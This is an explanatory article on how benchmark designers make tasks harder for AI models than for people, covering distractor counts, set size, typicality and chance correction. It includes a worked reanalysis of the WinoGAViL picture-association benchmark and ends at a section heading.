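# Benchmark difficulty that falls on models and not on people: distractor counts, candidate-set size and typicality

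## What does it mean for difficulty to fall on models and not on people?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with an agreed way of scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Designers usually make a benchmark harder by asking for more knowledge or skill. Some instead look for tasks that nearly anyone can do and that current models get wrong. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of a yearly competition in abstract puzzles, gives the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

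In a small example item, the solver sees the word *werewolf* with pictures of a puppy, a full moon, a teapot, a bicycle and a lighthouse, and must pick the two pictures that go best with the word. The puppy and the moon are the *targets*, or correct candidates. The other three are *distractors*, wrong candidates that could mislead. (The term also covers irrelevant material, such as a useless clue in a logic puzzle.) Targets and distractors together form the *candidate set*, and the number of candidates is the *set size*, written N, which is 5 here.

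Adding a violin, a cactus, a fox, a street lamp, a sheep, a glass of milk and a ladder raises the number of candidates to N = 12 but leaves the cue and the targets unchanged. Most people would probably still pick the puppy and the moon, perhaps after a longer look, but a model might not. The cue and its two targets come from *WinoGAViL*, by Bitton, Bitton-Guetta and colleagues (2022), a picture-association game with sets of 5 to 12 candidates; the distractors here are invented.

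### Two curves and the gap between them

For any solver, human or machine, a difficulty curve plots the share of items it gets right against some feature that makes items harder. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) includes such curves for 15 language models, plotting success against the level of ability an item demands. In the werewolf example, the horizontal axis is the number of pictures.

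The designer wants the model's curve to fall while the human curve stays flat. Write H(N) for human accuracy at set size N and M(N) for model accuracy. The *human-model gap* is H(N) − M(N), with both groups working on the same items under the same scoring. What matters is how much the gap changes between the short list and the long one:

change in gap = [H(12) − M(12)] − [H(5) − M(5)]

Suppose a model drops from 80% to 60% when the list grows. If people drop from 95% to 75%, the gap stays at 15 points, and the longer list is equally harder for both. If people drop only from 95% to 94%, the gap widens from 15 points to 34, and the longer list is harder almost only for the model. The model drops 20 points in both cases, so a paper that reports only that drop doesn't show which case applies.

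What is hard for models is to some extent hard for people too, but difficulty is not a property of the item alone. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares vision-language models with children on six cognitive tasks, found that the two groups broadly agreed on which tasks were hard. They agreed much less on which items within a task were hard, with correlations that were mostly positive but small. The children did relatively better than the models on addition and worse on fractions. They also found flat shapes easier to rotate mentally than three-dimensional ones, while the models did better with three-dimensional shapes.

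*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents on long computer tasks, shows a similar pattern, with human and agent difficulty disagreeing mostly on the easier tasks. Of the tasks that should take a person over two hours, 76.3% were also hard for agents. Of those that should take a person under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents. However, human difficulty here is an estimate of how long a task takes, which doesn't show whether people can complete it.

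Evidence about human performance is often the weaker part of the comparison. *BrainBench* (2026) contains 100 commonsense questions intended to be trivially easy for people, and on three of them none of eight models answered correctly in any run. Those three may reveal a real blind spot in the models, or people may get them wrong too. *BrainBench* acknowledges that it has no formal human baseline to distinguish these possibilities.

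Even with people's answers, researchers must still choose which human score to compare a model with. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives 100% for expert panels and 60% for the average individual. A model that scored 60% would be level with the average individual but 40 points behind the expert panels. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced those puzzles, human scores also vary from study to study with who takes part, how motivated they are, how long they have and what interface they use. A high human score also doesn't mean that the questions took little effort. In *GAIA*, by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, people reached 92%, but they needed about 6 minutes for the simplest questions and 17 for the most complex.

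The model's score can change just as much. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents small games without instructions and reports that people could solve every one, while the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the human figure counts games that people could solve, while the model score also depends on how many moves the model used. Model scores also depended on the test set-up. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. By September, the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 98.6% under one that preserved its reasoning between requests, both at maximum reasoning effort, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. So part of the apparent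 gap between people and models came from the software around the model.

### Why anyone would want such a test

One reason to make a benchmark harder for models is to rank them. When every good model scores close to the maximum, the scores no longer show which is better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest yet seen. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that difference. The index approaches 1 as the top scores bunch together. The standard error is calculated with the square root of the number of test items instead of the number itself, so that very large tests do not dominate the comparison. On a test of 10,000 items with a best score of 92% and a fifth-best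 of 90%, the index is 0.78. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks examined were in that range.

Whether a benchmark counts as saturated can depend on how saturation is defined. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) built *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* to replace BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, because models already scored above 90% on it. Akhtar and colleagues, however, list BIG-Bench Hard among the benchmarks that remain unsaturated. The first team probably considered how high the scores were, and the second how spread out they were. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation can be good news, since models may have mastered the task if the test was valid, in which case nothing needs repair.

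Ranking models requires only a test on which they get middling and different scores, whether or not people find it easy. A test that every model fails ranks them no better than one that every model passes. In March 2026, all model scores on ARC-AGI-3 were below 1%, so it could hardly have ranked them.

A stronger reason to keep people's scores high is that it makes the answer key easier to trust. Mialon and colleagues argue that as tasks get harder for people, fewer people can check the answers, and they ask how anyone would grade solutions to mathematics problems that only a few people in the world can solve. When almost everyone independently gives the same answer, the key is probably right and a model that differs from it is probably wrong. When people disagree, a model's "error" may just be another opinion. *HUME* (2025) had people do the sorting and matching tasks that researchers use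 to test text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. It labels tasks with low agreement between people as problematic benchmarks. The werewolf item carries the same risk, because someone could defend "fox" as the answer.

Benchmark designers also hope that a gap between people and models will point to a missing ability. *ARC-AGI-3* is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level general intelligence, and its games exclude language and outside knowledge for that reason. If people without special training can do a task, a model that fails it isn't failing because it lacks some obscure fact. That inference is sensible, but the failure could still have other causes, and the effect of two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol is a good reason to check them.

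By contrast, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of expert questions in 57 subjects from law to physics, is difficult for almost everyone who has not studied the subject. Mialon and colleagues quote scores of 34.5% for people without the relevant training, an estimated 89.8% for experts, and 86.4% for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. Untrained people's score minus GPT-4's is about −52 points, so the difficulty falls on people. A harder set of expert science questions may lower models' scores and may be very useful for measuring knowledge, but it will also lower most people's scores. Mialon and colleagues instead used conceptually simple questions, on which people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plug-in tools scored 15%.

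### Where the extra difficulty comes from

The simplest method is to add distractors, for example by increasing the number of pictures from five to twelve. Similarly, in the counting task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, the solver has to count objects of a certain type in a very long list that includes many kinds of irrelevant entries.

A designer can also keep N fixed and change how the candidates relate to each other. A *cluster* is a group of candidates that seem to belong together and so are plausible choices for the same answer. Among the twelve pictures, the puppy, the fox and the sheep form a small cluster of furry animals, of which only the puppy is a target. Replacing the violin, the cactus and the ladder with a cat, a bear and a goat doubles the size of the cluster while N stays at 12. The solver now has to decide which animal fits best, whereas before, noticing an animal was nearly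 enough. Clusters can also overlap. For example, a picture of a dog howling at the moon belongs with both the animals and the night sky. This method makes the answer key hardest to get right, since a distractor close enough to mislead a model may also be a correct answer.

The remaining method is to use untypical items. *Typicality* is how good an example of its category people judge something to be; a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a collection of 235 problems that grew out of questions from students in an AI course, gives the example of drawing a dog with five legs, which is highly untypical. People find this task almost trivial, but models still get it wrong. Zhou and colleagues use "atypicality" to mean how unusual a test item is, as a guard against models that have memorised something similar. Typicality as defined here doesn't depend on what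 a model has seen, so a penguin is an untypical bird even if the model has seen many pictures of penguins.

None of these methods guarantees that a task will become harder for models and not for people. Kazemi and colleagues wanted a harder version of a task in which the model works out whether a chain of "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not" is true. They made the chains much longer. A person would have found that exhausting, but the model's accuracy stayed high because it wrote the chain as a line of Python code and evaluated it directly. Replacing some of the "True"s and "False"s with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" prevented this. The team kept revising each task until two reference models both scored below 70%. The rule is based only on model scores, so it can produce a test that is hard for models without showing whether it is also hard for people.

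### Allowing for lucky guesses

Some of the change in a score comes from guessing. The *chance level* is the score to expect from picking at random. With one right answer among N options, it is 1/N. For the werewolf item, which needs two pictures, a random pair is right one time in 10 with five candidates and one time in 66 with twelve. The chance level is high when there are few options. Kazemi and colleagues note that 8 of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard had only two possible answers and another 5 had at most five.

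The *chance-corrected score* takes the floor away:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for chance puts random guessing at 0% and all correct answers at 100%. The same raw score is then a better performance when there are more options, because chance is lower. If a model gets 60% right with 4 options, chance is 25% and the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 47%. If it gets 60% right with 10 options, chance is 10% and the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 56%.

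The correction also affects the gap between people and the model. Suppose people score 95% and the model 60% with 4 options, and moving to 10 options changes only the odds of a lucky guess. People would then score 94% and the model 52%. The raw gap grows from 35 points to 42 although neither has become worse at the task, while the corrected gap stays at 47 points. The formula assumes that a solver who does not know the answer guesses evenly among all the options. Real solvers often rule a few out, so the formula is only a first approximation.

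### Two questions to put to any harder test

Some of the extra difficulty for models is only arithmetic. Lucky guesses affect scores this way, and so does what Zhou and colleagues call amalgamation, in which the designer bundles ten easy sums into one exercise and gives credit only if all ten are right. If a person gets 99% of single sums right and a model gets 95%, with independent errors, the person scores about 90% on the bundle and the model about 60%. The gap grows from 4 points to 30, although the sums are no harder. The bundle magnifies a small weakness the model already had rather than revealing a new one, but it may still be worth using to measure reliability over many steps.

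The extra difficulty may not concern the ability that the test names. A model might miss the moon among twelve pictures because it cannot connect werewolves with moons, or because twelve pictures on one screen are too small for it to make out. Only the first is a failure of association. A correct answer may not show the named ability either. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared the rules that models and people gave for their answers to abstract puzzles with the ideas the puzzles' designers had in mind. Some of the models' rules relied on shortcuts, so a high score did not establish that a model had grasped the intended idea.

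## Did more candidate images separate models from people in WinoGAViL?

In WinoGAViL, the source of the werewolf item, larger candidate sets lowered a model's score much more than people's, but most of that separation disappears once the scores allow for guessing. Bitton and colleagues compared sets of 5 or 6 pictures with sets of 10 or 12. People scored 92% on the smaller sets and 90% on the larger ones, while one version of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, fell from 53% to 41%. The team concluded that models struggle with the increased difficulty and people are robust to it, a clear early example of the claim that larger sets are harder only for models. But a random guesser's score would also have fallen, by about 16 points.

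### How the game produced its items

The items come from an online game modelled on the card game Codenames. One player, the spymaster, sees a random set of 5, 6, 10 or 12 pictures, types a single-word cue and marks the pictures that go with it, usually two. A rival AI model, a small version of CLIP known as RN50, then tries to find the marked pictures, as do three other people.

Paid crowdworkers played the game. A spymaster earned 7 cents for a turn of two cues, plus up to 27 cents for each cue that fooled the model. The bonus required the three human solvers to average a score of at least 80%. Without that condition, the easiest way to fool the model would have been to give a cue that nobody could understand.

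In one item the cue was "pogonophile", a lover of beards, and the targets were pictures for the words *bison*, *beard* and *shave*. CLIP picked the bison and two wrong pictures. All three people found all three targets.

Bitton and colleagues scored answers with the *Jaccard index*, which compares the pictures a solver chose with the pictures in the answer key:

Jaccard index = (pictures in both the answer and the key) / (pictures in either)

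CLIP's answer to "pogonophile" had one picture in common with the key, and the two lists together contained five different pictures, so it scored 1/5, or 20%. CLIP found a third of the targets, but its score was lower because wrong choices increase the denominator. When an item has two targets and a solver picks two pictures, the only possible scores are 0%, 33% and 100%.

Spymasters wrote 5,982 cues. The researchers kept only those on which the three solvers averaged at least 80%, which left 2,714 of the 4,482 cues with small sets (61%) and 854 of the 1,500 with large sets (57%). To make the test depend as little as possible on one model, they did not discard cues that CLIP had solved.

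Under the 80% rule, one solver's single wrong pick can remove an item. Suppose an item has two targets, two solvers find both, and the third finds one target and picks one wrong picture. Their average is (100 + 100 + 33) / 3, or 78%, so the rule removes the item. About four in five of the surviving items had two targets, so most items survived only because all three solvers chose exactly the spymaster's pictures. Of the first 100 items shown in a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, 98 had perfect scores from all three solvers.

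### The published scores

After that filtering, the original solvers were bound to score very high, so WinoGAViL used new people for the comparison with models. Three of them answered each item in a tenth of the data, or about 271 small sets and 85 large ones. They scored 92% and 90%, a difference that means little with samples of this size.

WinoGAViL tested seven models without first training them on its data. Most of them scored each picture separately for how well it matched the cue, then chose the top two, or the top three if there were three targets. ViLT, the best of the seven, scored 55% on the small sets and 52% on the large ones. CLIP ViT-B/32, a mid-sized CLIP, fell from 53% to 41%, and CLIP-ViL, which uses CLIP as its visual component, fell from 47% to 15%.

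The change in the human-model gap shows how much these results differ:

- for ViLT, (90 − 52) − (92 − 55) = 1 point
- for CLIP ViT-B/32, (90 − 41) − (92 − 53) = 10 points
- for CLIP-ViL, (90 − 15) − (92 − 47) = 30 points

The best model was far behind people at both set sizes, but the gap was barely wider with the larger sets. The claim that models struggle with more candidates comes from the other models' results, mainly those of the CLIP family.

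### How much of the fall was lost luck?

With five pictures and two targets, a random pair is entirely right one time in ten and half right six times in ten. A half-right pair scores 33%, so random guessing averages 0.1 × 100% + 0.6 × 33%, or 30%. With twelve pictures, the same calculation gives 12%. One spymaster complained that with five or six pictures the AI sometimes "clearly guessed and got it right".

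Bitton and colleagues put chance at 38%, 34%, 24% and 17% for 5, 6, 10 and 12 pictures. Those figures are too high for the items they used. In Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for WinoGAViL*, the description that accompanies the data, the 38% for five pictures is the plain average of chance with two targets (30%) and with three (46%). But 1,091 of the 1,325 five-picture items had two targets, so the real figure is nearer 33%. The card also gives 19% for twelve pictures, where the paper has 17%.

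The paper's appendix lists how many items had each combination of set size and number of targets. Weighting the chance levels by those counts gives 30% for the small sets and 14% for the large ones. The corrected scores below are calculated from those two figures and the published raw scores, and do not appear in the paper.

| Solver | Raw, 5–6 pictures | Raw, 10–12 pictures | Corrected, 5–6 | Corrected, 10–12 |
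|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 90% | 89% | 88% |
| ViLT | 55% | 52% | 36% | 44% |
| X-VLM | 53% | 46% | 33% | 37% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 53% | 40% | 33% | 30% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 53% | 41% | 33% | 31% |
| CLIP RN50x64 | 50% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| CLIP RN50 | 50% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| CLIP-ViL | 47% | 15% | 24% | 1% |

Most of the drops nearly disappear. The 12-point drop for CLIP ViT-B/32 shrinks to about 2 points, and ViLT and X-VLM do better on the large sets than on the small ones. Measured this way, ViLT's gap to people narrows from 53 points to 44.

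A rougher correction for chance, using the midpoints of the paper's own chance levels (36% for the small sets and 20.5% for the large), gives similar results. The corrected scores on the small and large sets are about 27% and 26% for CLIP ViT-B/32, 30% and 40% for ViLT, and about 87% on both for people. The one difference is that CLIP-ViL appears to fall below chance on the large sets, whereas the weighted figures put it at chance.

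CLIP-ViL is the only model whose corrected score falls sharply, from clearly better than chance with five or six pictures to no better than chance with ten or twelve. Bitton and colleagues suggest that its training objective suits the task less well than those of the other models. That could explain a low score at both sizes, but not the fall between them. The fall may be real, or it may come from how the team ran or scored this one model. Either way, it is weak support for a conclusion about models in general.

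Limiting the correction to items with two targets avoids averaging, because the chance level for those items is exact. The appendix gives results for these items for CLIP RN50, the rival model in the game. With 12 pictures instead of 5, its raw score fell from 52% to 37% while people stayed at 90%, so the gap grew by 15 points. After correction, CLIP RN50 went from 31% to 29% and people from 86% to 89%, so the gap grew by about 6 points. The human figure for 12 pictures probably rests on only a few dozen items, so even this smaller increase is uncertain.

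People's corrected scores are still at least twice those of every model in the table, and the gap is large even with only five images. But the correction removes the evidence that larger sets widened the gap much.

### Different cues, and items that people had already solved

Even the corrected scores do not isolate the effect of set size, because the large sets use different pictures and different cues from spymasters instead of adding distractors to the small sets. With the same pictures and targets, a change of cue alone can take a model's score on an item from 100% to 0%. In the items that Hugging Face shows, one set of six pictures stands for the words *disc*, *field*, *spy*, *yak*, *green* and *grass*. The disc and the yak are the targets for both the cue "brown" and the cue "charge". CLIP found both targets for "brown" and neither for "charge", while people solved both items perfectly.

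A bigger set also gives the spymaster more pairs to choose from, 66 instead of 10. The spymaster could use that choice to find a pair that is harder for the model, but could also find one that fits a cue unusually well, which would help both models and people. Those better matches may be why ViLT's corrected score went up. A cleaner experiment would add seven pictures to each five-picture item, keep the cue and targets the same, and give both versions to people and models.

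The selection rule may also partly explain why human scores stayed flat as the candidate sets grew. If seven extra pictures confuse people, the solvers disagree, their average score falls below 80% and the item is dropped. The large sets that remain are then the ones in which the extra pictures did not trouble people. Consistent with this, the share of items that survived was slightly lower for the large sets.

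The filter seems mainly to have raised people's scores, which were already about equal across set sizes once corrected for guessing. Before filtering, people averaged 84% on the small sets and 80% on the large ones, a fall of 4 points compared with 2 afterwards. If the mix of two-target and three-target items was about the same before filtering, correcting those scores for guessing gives 77% at both sizes. CLIP RN50 averaged 50% on the small sets and 35% on the large ones both before and after filtering, so the items that people could not agree on were apparently no harder for it than the rest.

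WinoGAViL screened its solvers as well as its items. To play as a solver, a crowdworker had to average over 80% on ten challenging examples, and all the workers came from the US, the UK, Australia or New Zealand. Some solvers said they had needed a good knowledge of pop culture. The 84% and 80% scores therefore come from people who had already shown they were good at this kind of puzzle, and an unselected group might find twelve pictures harder.

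### What separated models from people more clearly

The researchers built a second set of items without the game. They started from *Small World of Words*, a project in which people see a cue and reply with the first three words that come to mind, such as "bird" and "baby" for "stork". They turned the words into pictures and added random distractors that the project's participants had not linked to the cue. Each item had 5 or 6 pictures, like the game's small sets, and had to meet the same 80% rule. People scored 95% on these items and the best models scored 74%, compared with 92% and 55% on the game's small sets.

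The best model score therefore differed by 19 points with the same number of candidates. Doubling the number of candidates in the game changed most models' scores by less than that, even before any correction. The comparison cannot show whether the cues or the distractors made the game's items harder, since both differ. The cues seem the more likely cause, because the pictures in the game were also chosen at random and the spymaster's skill was in choosing the word.

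The spymasters' skill seems to have been partly a knowledge of CLIP, the model they were paid to beat. On the word-association items, ViLT was the worst of the seven models, with 59%, and the four versions of CLIP scored between 70% and 74%. On the game's small sets, ViLT scored only 4 points lower and was the best, while the CLIP models dropped by 20 points or more. X-VLM, which is not a version of CLIP, dropped by 15, so the game's items were not hard for CLIP alone, but the change in ranking suggests that part of their difficulty was specific to it.

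The spymasters' comments also suggest this. One admitted to sometimes giving up on a good cue and writing a "performance cue", which used a known quirk of the AI and was still easy for people. Words such as "human", "male" and "female" worked well, as did parts of the body. Bitton and colleagues argue that their method limits this kind of targeting, because a spymaster had only one attempt per cue and could not keep adjusting it until the model failed. That is an advantage over designs that allow repeated attempts, but a spymaster who wrote hundreds of cues could still learn from one item what to try in the next.

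The gap between CLIP ViT-B/32 and people also depended heavily on the kind of association. WinoGAViL sorted about 1,000 pairs of a cue and a picture from the larger sets (10 or 12 pictures) by how the cue related to the picture. When the cue named the most prominent thing in the picture, CLIP was right 75% of the time and people 98%, a gap of 23 points. When the cue referred to a less prominent visual feature of that particular picture, CLIP was right 36% of the time and people 93%, a gap of 57 points. Because the sets were similar in size, chance should be roughly equal for the two groups, so lucky guesses cannot explain the difference.

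This is much better evidence of difficulty that falls on models than the comparison of set sizes, because the change halved the model's accuracy and barely affected people's. The researchers attribute the gap to the models' training, which they say resembles direct visual detection, where the text names what the picture plainly shows. A cue such as "horn" for a television whose aerial looks like one is further from that training. Typicality may also play a part, as few people would think of a television as a good example of something with horns. There were only 67 salient pairs, though, and the model tested was a close relative of the one the spymasters had learned to fool.

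A model can fail at recognising the picture or at making the association. When the researchers replaced the pictures in the word-association items with the words they stood for, CLIP ViT-L/14 rose from 74% to 86%, and a text-only model reached 91%, not far below the 95% that people scored with pictures. On those items, then, much of the models' difficulty was in recognising the pictures. For the game's own items, the researchers tested text models on automatic captions, and the best scored 55% on the small sets and 47% on the large ones, about as well as the models given pictures. This result does not show which step failed, because a caption for the television might not mention its aerial.

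Oddly, training on the game's data improved the model's score only on the large sets. The researchers added a small classifier to CLIP ViT-B/32 and trained it on 9,326 pairs of cues and pictures, repeating the experiment five times with different samples. The score rose from 42% to 49% on the large sets and stayed about the same on the small ones, at 53% before training and 52% after. Bitton and colleagues take this to mean that the model can use the training only in particularly hard cases, where a random guess is less likely to succeed.

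Correcting for chance makes that reading less convincing. After training, the model's corrected score was about 31% on the small sets and 41% on the large ones, which were supposed to be harder. The rise of 7 points is only about twice the variation between runs (±3 points), and it could shrink in a larger experiment. But if more candidates had been a serious obstacle for this model, a modest amount of training would probably not have turned them into an advantage.

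### Later models

All of these scores are from 2022, and the models had at most 620 million parameters. Researchers still use WinoGAViL, mostly to compare newer CLIP-type models. *LongProLIP* (2025) lists it among the 38 tasks of DataComp, a standard test suite for such models. *HQ-CLIP* (2025) reports DataComp results in which two models scored 52.8% and 51.8% on WinoGAViL. The 2022 scores of CLIP ViT-B/32 average about 50% over all 3,568 items. If the newer figures are averages of the same kind, three years of work on this type of model brought very little improvement. A single score for the whole dataset cannot show whether the large sets still cause a bigger drop.

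Researchers appear not to have published WinoGAViL scores for current general-purpose chat models, which can look at all twelve pictures at once and reason about the cue before answering. These models' results could be very different. A fair test would need new items, because the old ones have been on the web with their answers for years. New items could come from the game, and Bitton and colleagues planned to use stronger rival models in later versions.

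## How far should accuracy fall when only the list gets longer?

Adding wrong candidates to a list usually lowers a solver's accuracy even if its ability stays the same. WinoGAViL's larger sets also came with different cues, so they could not show how big a fall to expect from the extra candidates alone. That fall can be calculated, but it depends on how the solver chooses. A solver that gets 90% of questions right with 4 options would score 87%, 21% or 3% with 100 options under three simple accounts of choosing, all of which assume its ability is unchanged. *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (2020) reports that the accuracy of classifiers also usually falls as categories are added, by an amount that depends on the classifier and the data.

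### Three ways of choosing

The solver might work out the answer first and then look for it in the list, as people do with a sum. When it can't work the answer out, it guesses evenly among the options. If it knows the answer to a share k of the questions, its accuracy with N options is

P = k + (1 − k)/N

A score of 90% with 4 options means k is 86.7%, and lucky guesses account for the other 3.3 points. The score then falls to 88% with 10 options and 87% with 100, and it never drops below k however long the list gets.

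Alternatively, every candidate might attract the solver to some degree. Under Luce's choice rule, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, the probability of choosing a candidate is its strength divided by the combined strength of everything on the list. If all the distractors are equally strong rivals, each with r times the strength of the target, then

P = 1 / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Here 90% accuracy with 4 options gives r = 1/27, as in a lottery where the target has 27 tickets and each distractor has one. The target has 27 of the 30 tickets with 4 options, 27 of 36 (75%) with 10, and 27 of 126 (21%) with 100. Language models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax, a function of the same form in which a candidate's strength is *e* raised to the power of its score.

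In the harshest of the three accounts, each distractor has the same fixed chance of trapping the solver, independently of the others, and one trap is enough to make the answer wrong. An example is a proofreader looking for the only misspelt sentence on a page, if every correct sentence has a small chance of looking wrong. A solver with 90% accuracy on 4 options avoids all three distractors 90% of the time, so each one traps it about 3.5% of the time. With 10 options there are nine distractors, three times as many, so accuracy falls to 0.9³, or 73%. With 100 options there are 33 times as many, and accuracy falls to 0.9³³, or 3%.

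### When the evidence is noisy

Psychologists who study perception and memory often use a fourth account, signal detection theory. Each candidate produces an impression of some strength, which varies randomly from one occasion to the next, and the solver picks the candidate with the strongest impression. The target's impressions are stronger on average, by an amount called d′ ("d-prime"), measured in standard deviations of the noise. To be right, the solver needs the target's impression to exceed the largest of N − 1 noisy values:

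P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

The first factor, φ(x − d′), is a bell curve that gives the likelihood that the target's impression has strength x. The second, Φ(x)^(N−1), is the probability that all the distractors fall below x. The integral adds up the product of the two over every possible x.

*A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice* (Hacker and Ratcliff, 1979) covers lists of 2 to 1,000 options. An accuracy of 90% with 4 options corresponds to a d′ of 2.45. The same d′ gives about 80% with 10 options, 64% with 32, 37% with 256 and 23% with 1,000. The table has no column for 100 options, but evaluating the integral gives about 48%. R Documentation's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice* describes a function that calculates d′ from accuracy for a list of any length. Both the table and the function assume that the impressions are independent.

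Accuracy falls to 48% with 99 distractors because the strongest of them averages about 2.5 on the noise scale, almost level with the target's 2.45. The strongest of 3 distractors averages only about 0.85. Individual distractors are no more attractive in the longer list, but the list is more likely to include one with an unusually high value.

Luce's rule is closely related to this account. *How do people build up visual memory representations from sensory evidence?*, by Robinson, DeStefano and colleagues, shows that the two are mathematically equivalent if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution instead of a bell curve. The Gumbel distribution produces very high values more often, so accuracy falls faster under Luce's rule. To see which version fits people better, the researchers tested visual memory with different numbers of options. Someone who has seen a backpack, for example, might later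 have to pick it out from among one or seven objects they had not seen. A good measure of memory should not depend on the number of options. In their experiments, d′ stayed stable as that number changed, while the equivalent measure under Luce's rule did not. So, at least for this kind of task, people's accuracy should also fall as the list grows, at roughly the rate in the published table.

### What correcting for chance leaves in

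The table gives the raw and chance-corrected scores for all four accounts, each starting from 90% with 4 options.

| How the solver chooses | Raw, 4 options | Raw, 10 | Raw, 100 | Corrected, 4 | Corrected, 10 | Corrected, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows or guesses | 90% | 88% | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Bell-curve noise | 90% | 80% | 48% | 87% | 78% | 47% |
| Equal rivals (Luce) | 90% | 75% | 21% | 87% | 72% | 21% |
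| Independent traps | 90% | 73% | 3% | 87% | 70% | 2% |

The corrected score stays constant only for the solver that knows or guesses, because the correction formula comes from solving that account's equation for k. Under the other accounts, the score falls steeply even though the solver hasn't changed. A fall therefore shows that the solver does not simply know or guess, but not that it lacks an ability it seemed to have. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) treats any drop in the corrected score between 4 and 100 options as a sign of inflated competence. Its "Bubble Index" measures this drop on a scale where 0 means no drop, and the solver with equal rivals would score 0.76.

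Correcting for chance allows for a smaller fall in accuracy than the other accounts do, which strengthens the earlier conclusion about WinoGAViL. CLIP ViT-B/32 still lost two points after the correction, but a loss of that size would be unsurprising under any of the other accounts.

A longer list can also widen the gap between people and models. Suppose people score 99% with 4 options and a model scores 80%, and both choose by Luce's rule, with all wrong options equally attractive. With 10 options, people would score 97% and the model 57%. With 100, they would score 75% and 11%. The gap grows from 19 points to 40 and then to 64, and correcting for chance makes little difference (25, 44 and 65 points). Neither has become worse at judging a candidate, so the longer list only magnifies a difference that was already there, as with the bundle of ten sums.

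### The furthest that fixed scores can fall

In each of these accounts, the score a solver gives a candidate does not depend on the other candidates or on the order of the list. Such a solver is a *fixed-score chooser*. Most of the WinoGAViL models were fixed-score choosers by construction, because they scored each picture separately against the cue. A larger set could include a higher-scoring rival, but it could not change the score of any picture.

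Work by Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017) implies a limit on how far a fixed-score chooser's accuracy can fall. *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* presents a method for predicting, for instance, how well a face-recognition system tested on a few hundred people would do with many more. The method applies to what they call a marginal classifier, in which the score for each label doesn't depend on the other labels. If U is the probability that a given item's target outscores one randomly drawn distractor, then with N − 1 independently drawn distractors, the target outscores all of them with probability U^(N−1). Average accuracy with N options is therefore the average of U^(N−1) over all items.

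The limit comes from comparing 3 distractors with 99. For each item, let s = U³ be the probability that the target beats a group of three distractors. Ninety-nine distractors make 33 such groups, so the target beats them all with probability s³³. If s is 90% on every item, accuracy with 100 options is 0.9³³, or 3%, the same result as the independent-traps account.

Real items differ in difficulty, and that can only help. Suppose s is 100% on half of the items and 80% on the rest. Accuracy with 4 options is still 90%. With 100 options the solver still gets the easy half right and almost none of the others, since 0.8³³ is less than 0.1%, so it scores 50% instead of 3%. In general, the average of a 33rd power is never less than the 33rd power of the average, a case of what mathematicians call Jensen's inequality. So if a fixed-score chooser has accuracy p with 4 options, on average

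accuracy with 100 options ≥ p³³

The limit is very low unless the solver starts close to 100%. It is 3% for a solver that starts at 90%, 18% for one that starts at 95%, and 72% for one that starts at 99%. A fixed-score chooser could therefore fall from 90% to 10%. Accuracy below the limit proves that the longer list changed how the solver chose, but accuracy above it is inconclusive on its own, because the solver may have changed its way of choosing and still done fairly well.

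Measuring accuracy at an intermediate list size gives a tighter lower limit. Ninety-nine distractors can also be split into 11 groups of nine, so a solver that scores 88% with 10 options should score at least 0.88¹¹, or about 25%, with 100.

The proof requires the same questions at both list sizes, and extra distractors drawn independently from the same source as the original three. The second condition is easy to break. Suppose a question has only 99 distractors available, and one of them always beats the target. A random three will include it 3% of the time, so accuracy with 4 options is 97%, and the formula gives a limit of 36% with 100. But the full list always includes it, so actual accuracy is zero. The limit is reliable only if the pool of distractors is much larger than the longest list. A small sampling error in p also becomes a large error in p³³.

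Language models that read the whole list at once need not be fixed-score choosers, but some of the evidence against fixed scores is weak. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correct answer's score dropped sharply as the list grew, while the distractors' scores stayed fairly stable. It attributes the fall in accuracy mainly to weakening confidence in the correct answer. But these scores are logarithms of probabilities, which must add up to a fixed total, so the correct answer's score can drop even for a fixed-score chooser. In the lottery example, the target's probability drops from 90% to 21% although it still holds 27 tickets. Another experiment in the paper is more convincing. When the researchers kept the distractors the same and moved the correct answer further down the list, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, found it less often. A fixed-score chooser's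 accuracy would not depend on the order.

### MMLU-Pro changed its questions as well as its options

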